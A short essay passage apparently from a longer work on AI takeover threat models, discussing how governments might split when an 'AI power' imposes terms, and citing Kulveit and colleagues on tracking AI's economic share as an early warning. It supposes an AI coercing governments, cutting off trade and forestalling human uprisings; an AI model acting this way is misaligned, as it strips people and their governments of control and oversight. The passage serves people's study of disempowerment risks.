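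Humans would probably not all respond to an AI's terms in the same way. Denmark and Norway received similar German demands on the same morning in 1940, and Denmark submitted while Norway fought. An AI power could settle with the governments that accepted its terms and cut the others off from trade. If a government accepted while its public was divided, some of those who refused might attack it, as opponents of the Anglo-Irish Treaty did in Ireland. Others might attack data centres. If the AI power could not tell who was responsible, or did not care, a small group could start a war that most people had tried to avoid.

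People who wanted to refuse without a war would need to notice early that they were losing control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of the economy that AI systems produce and the fraction of major corporate decisions they make. If these figures rose quickly while humans still held more power than AI systems, people could object through elections and laws. Later, the same objection might require an uprising, which Kulveit and colleagues expect a state with advanced AI could predict and prevent.
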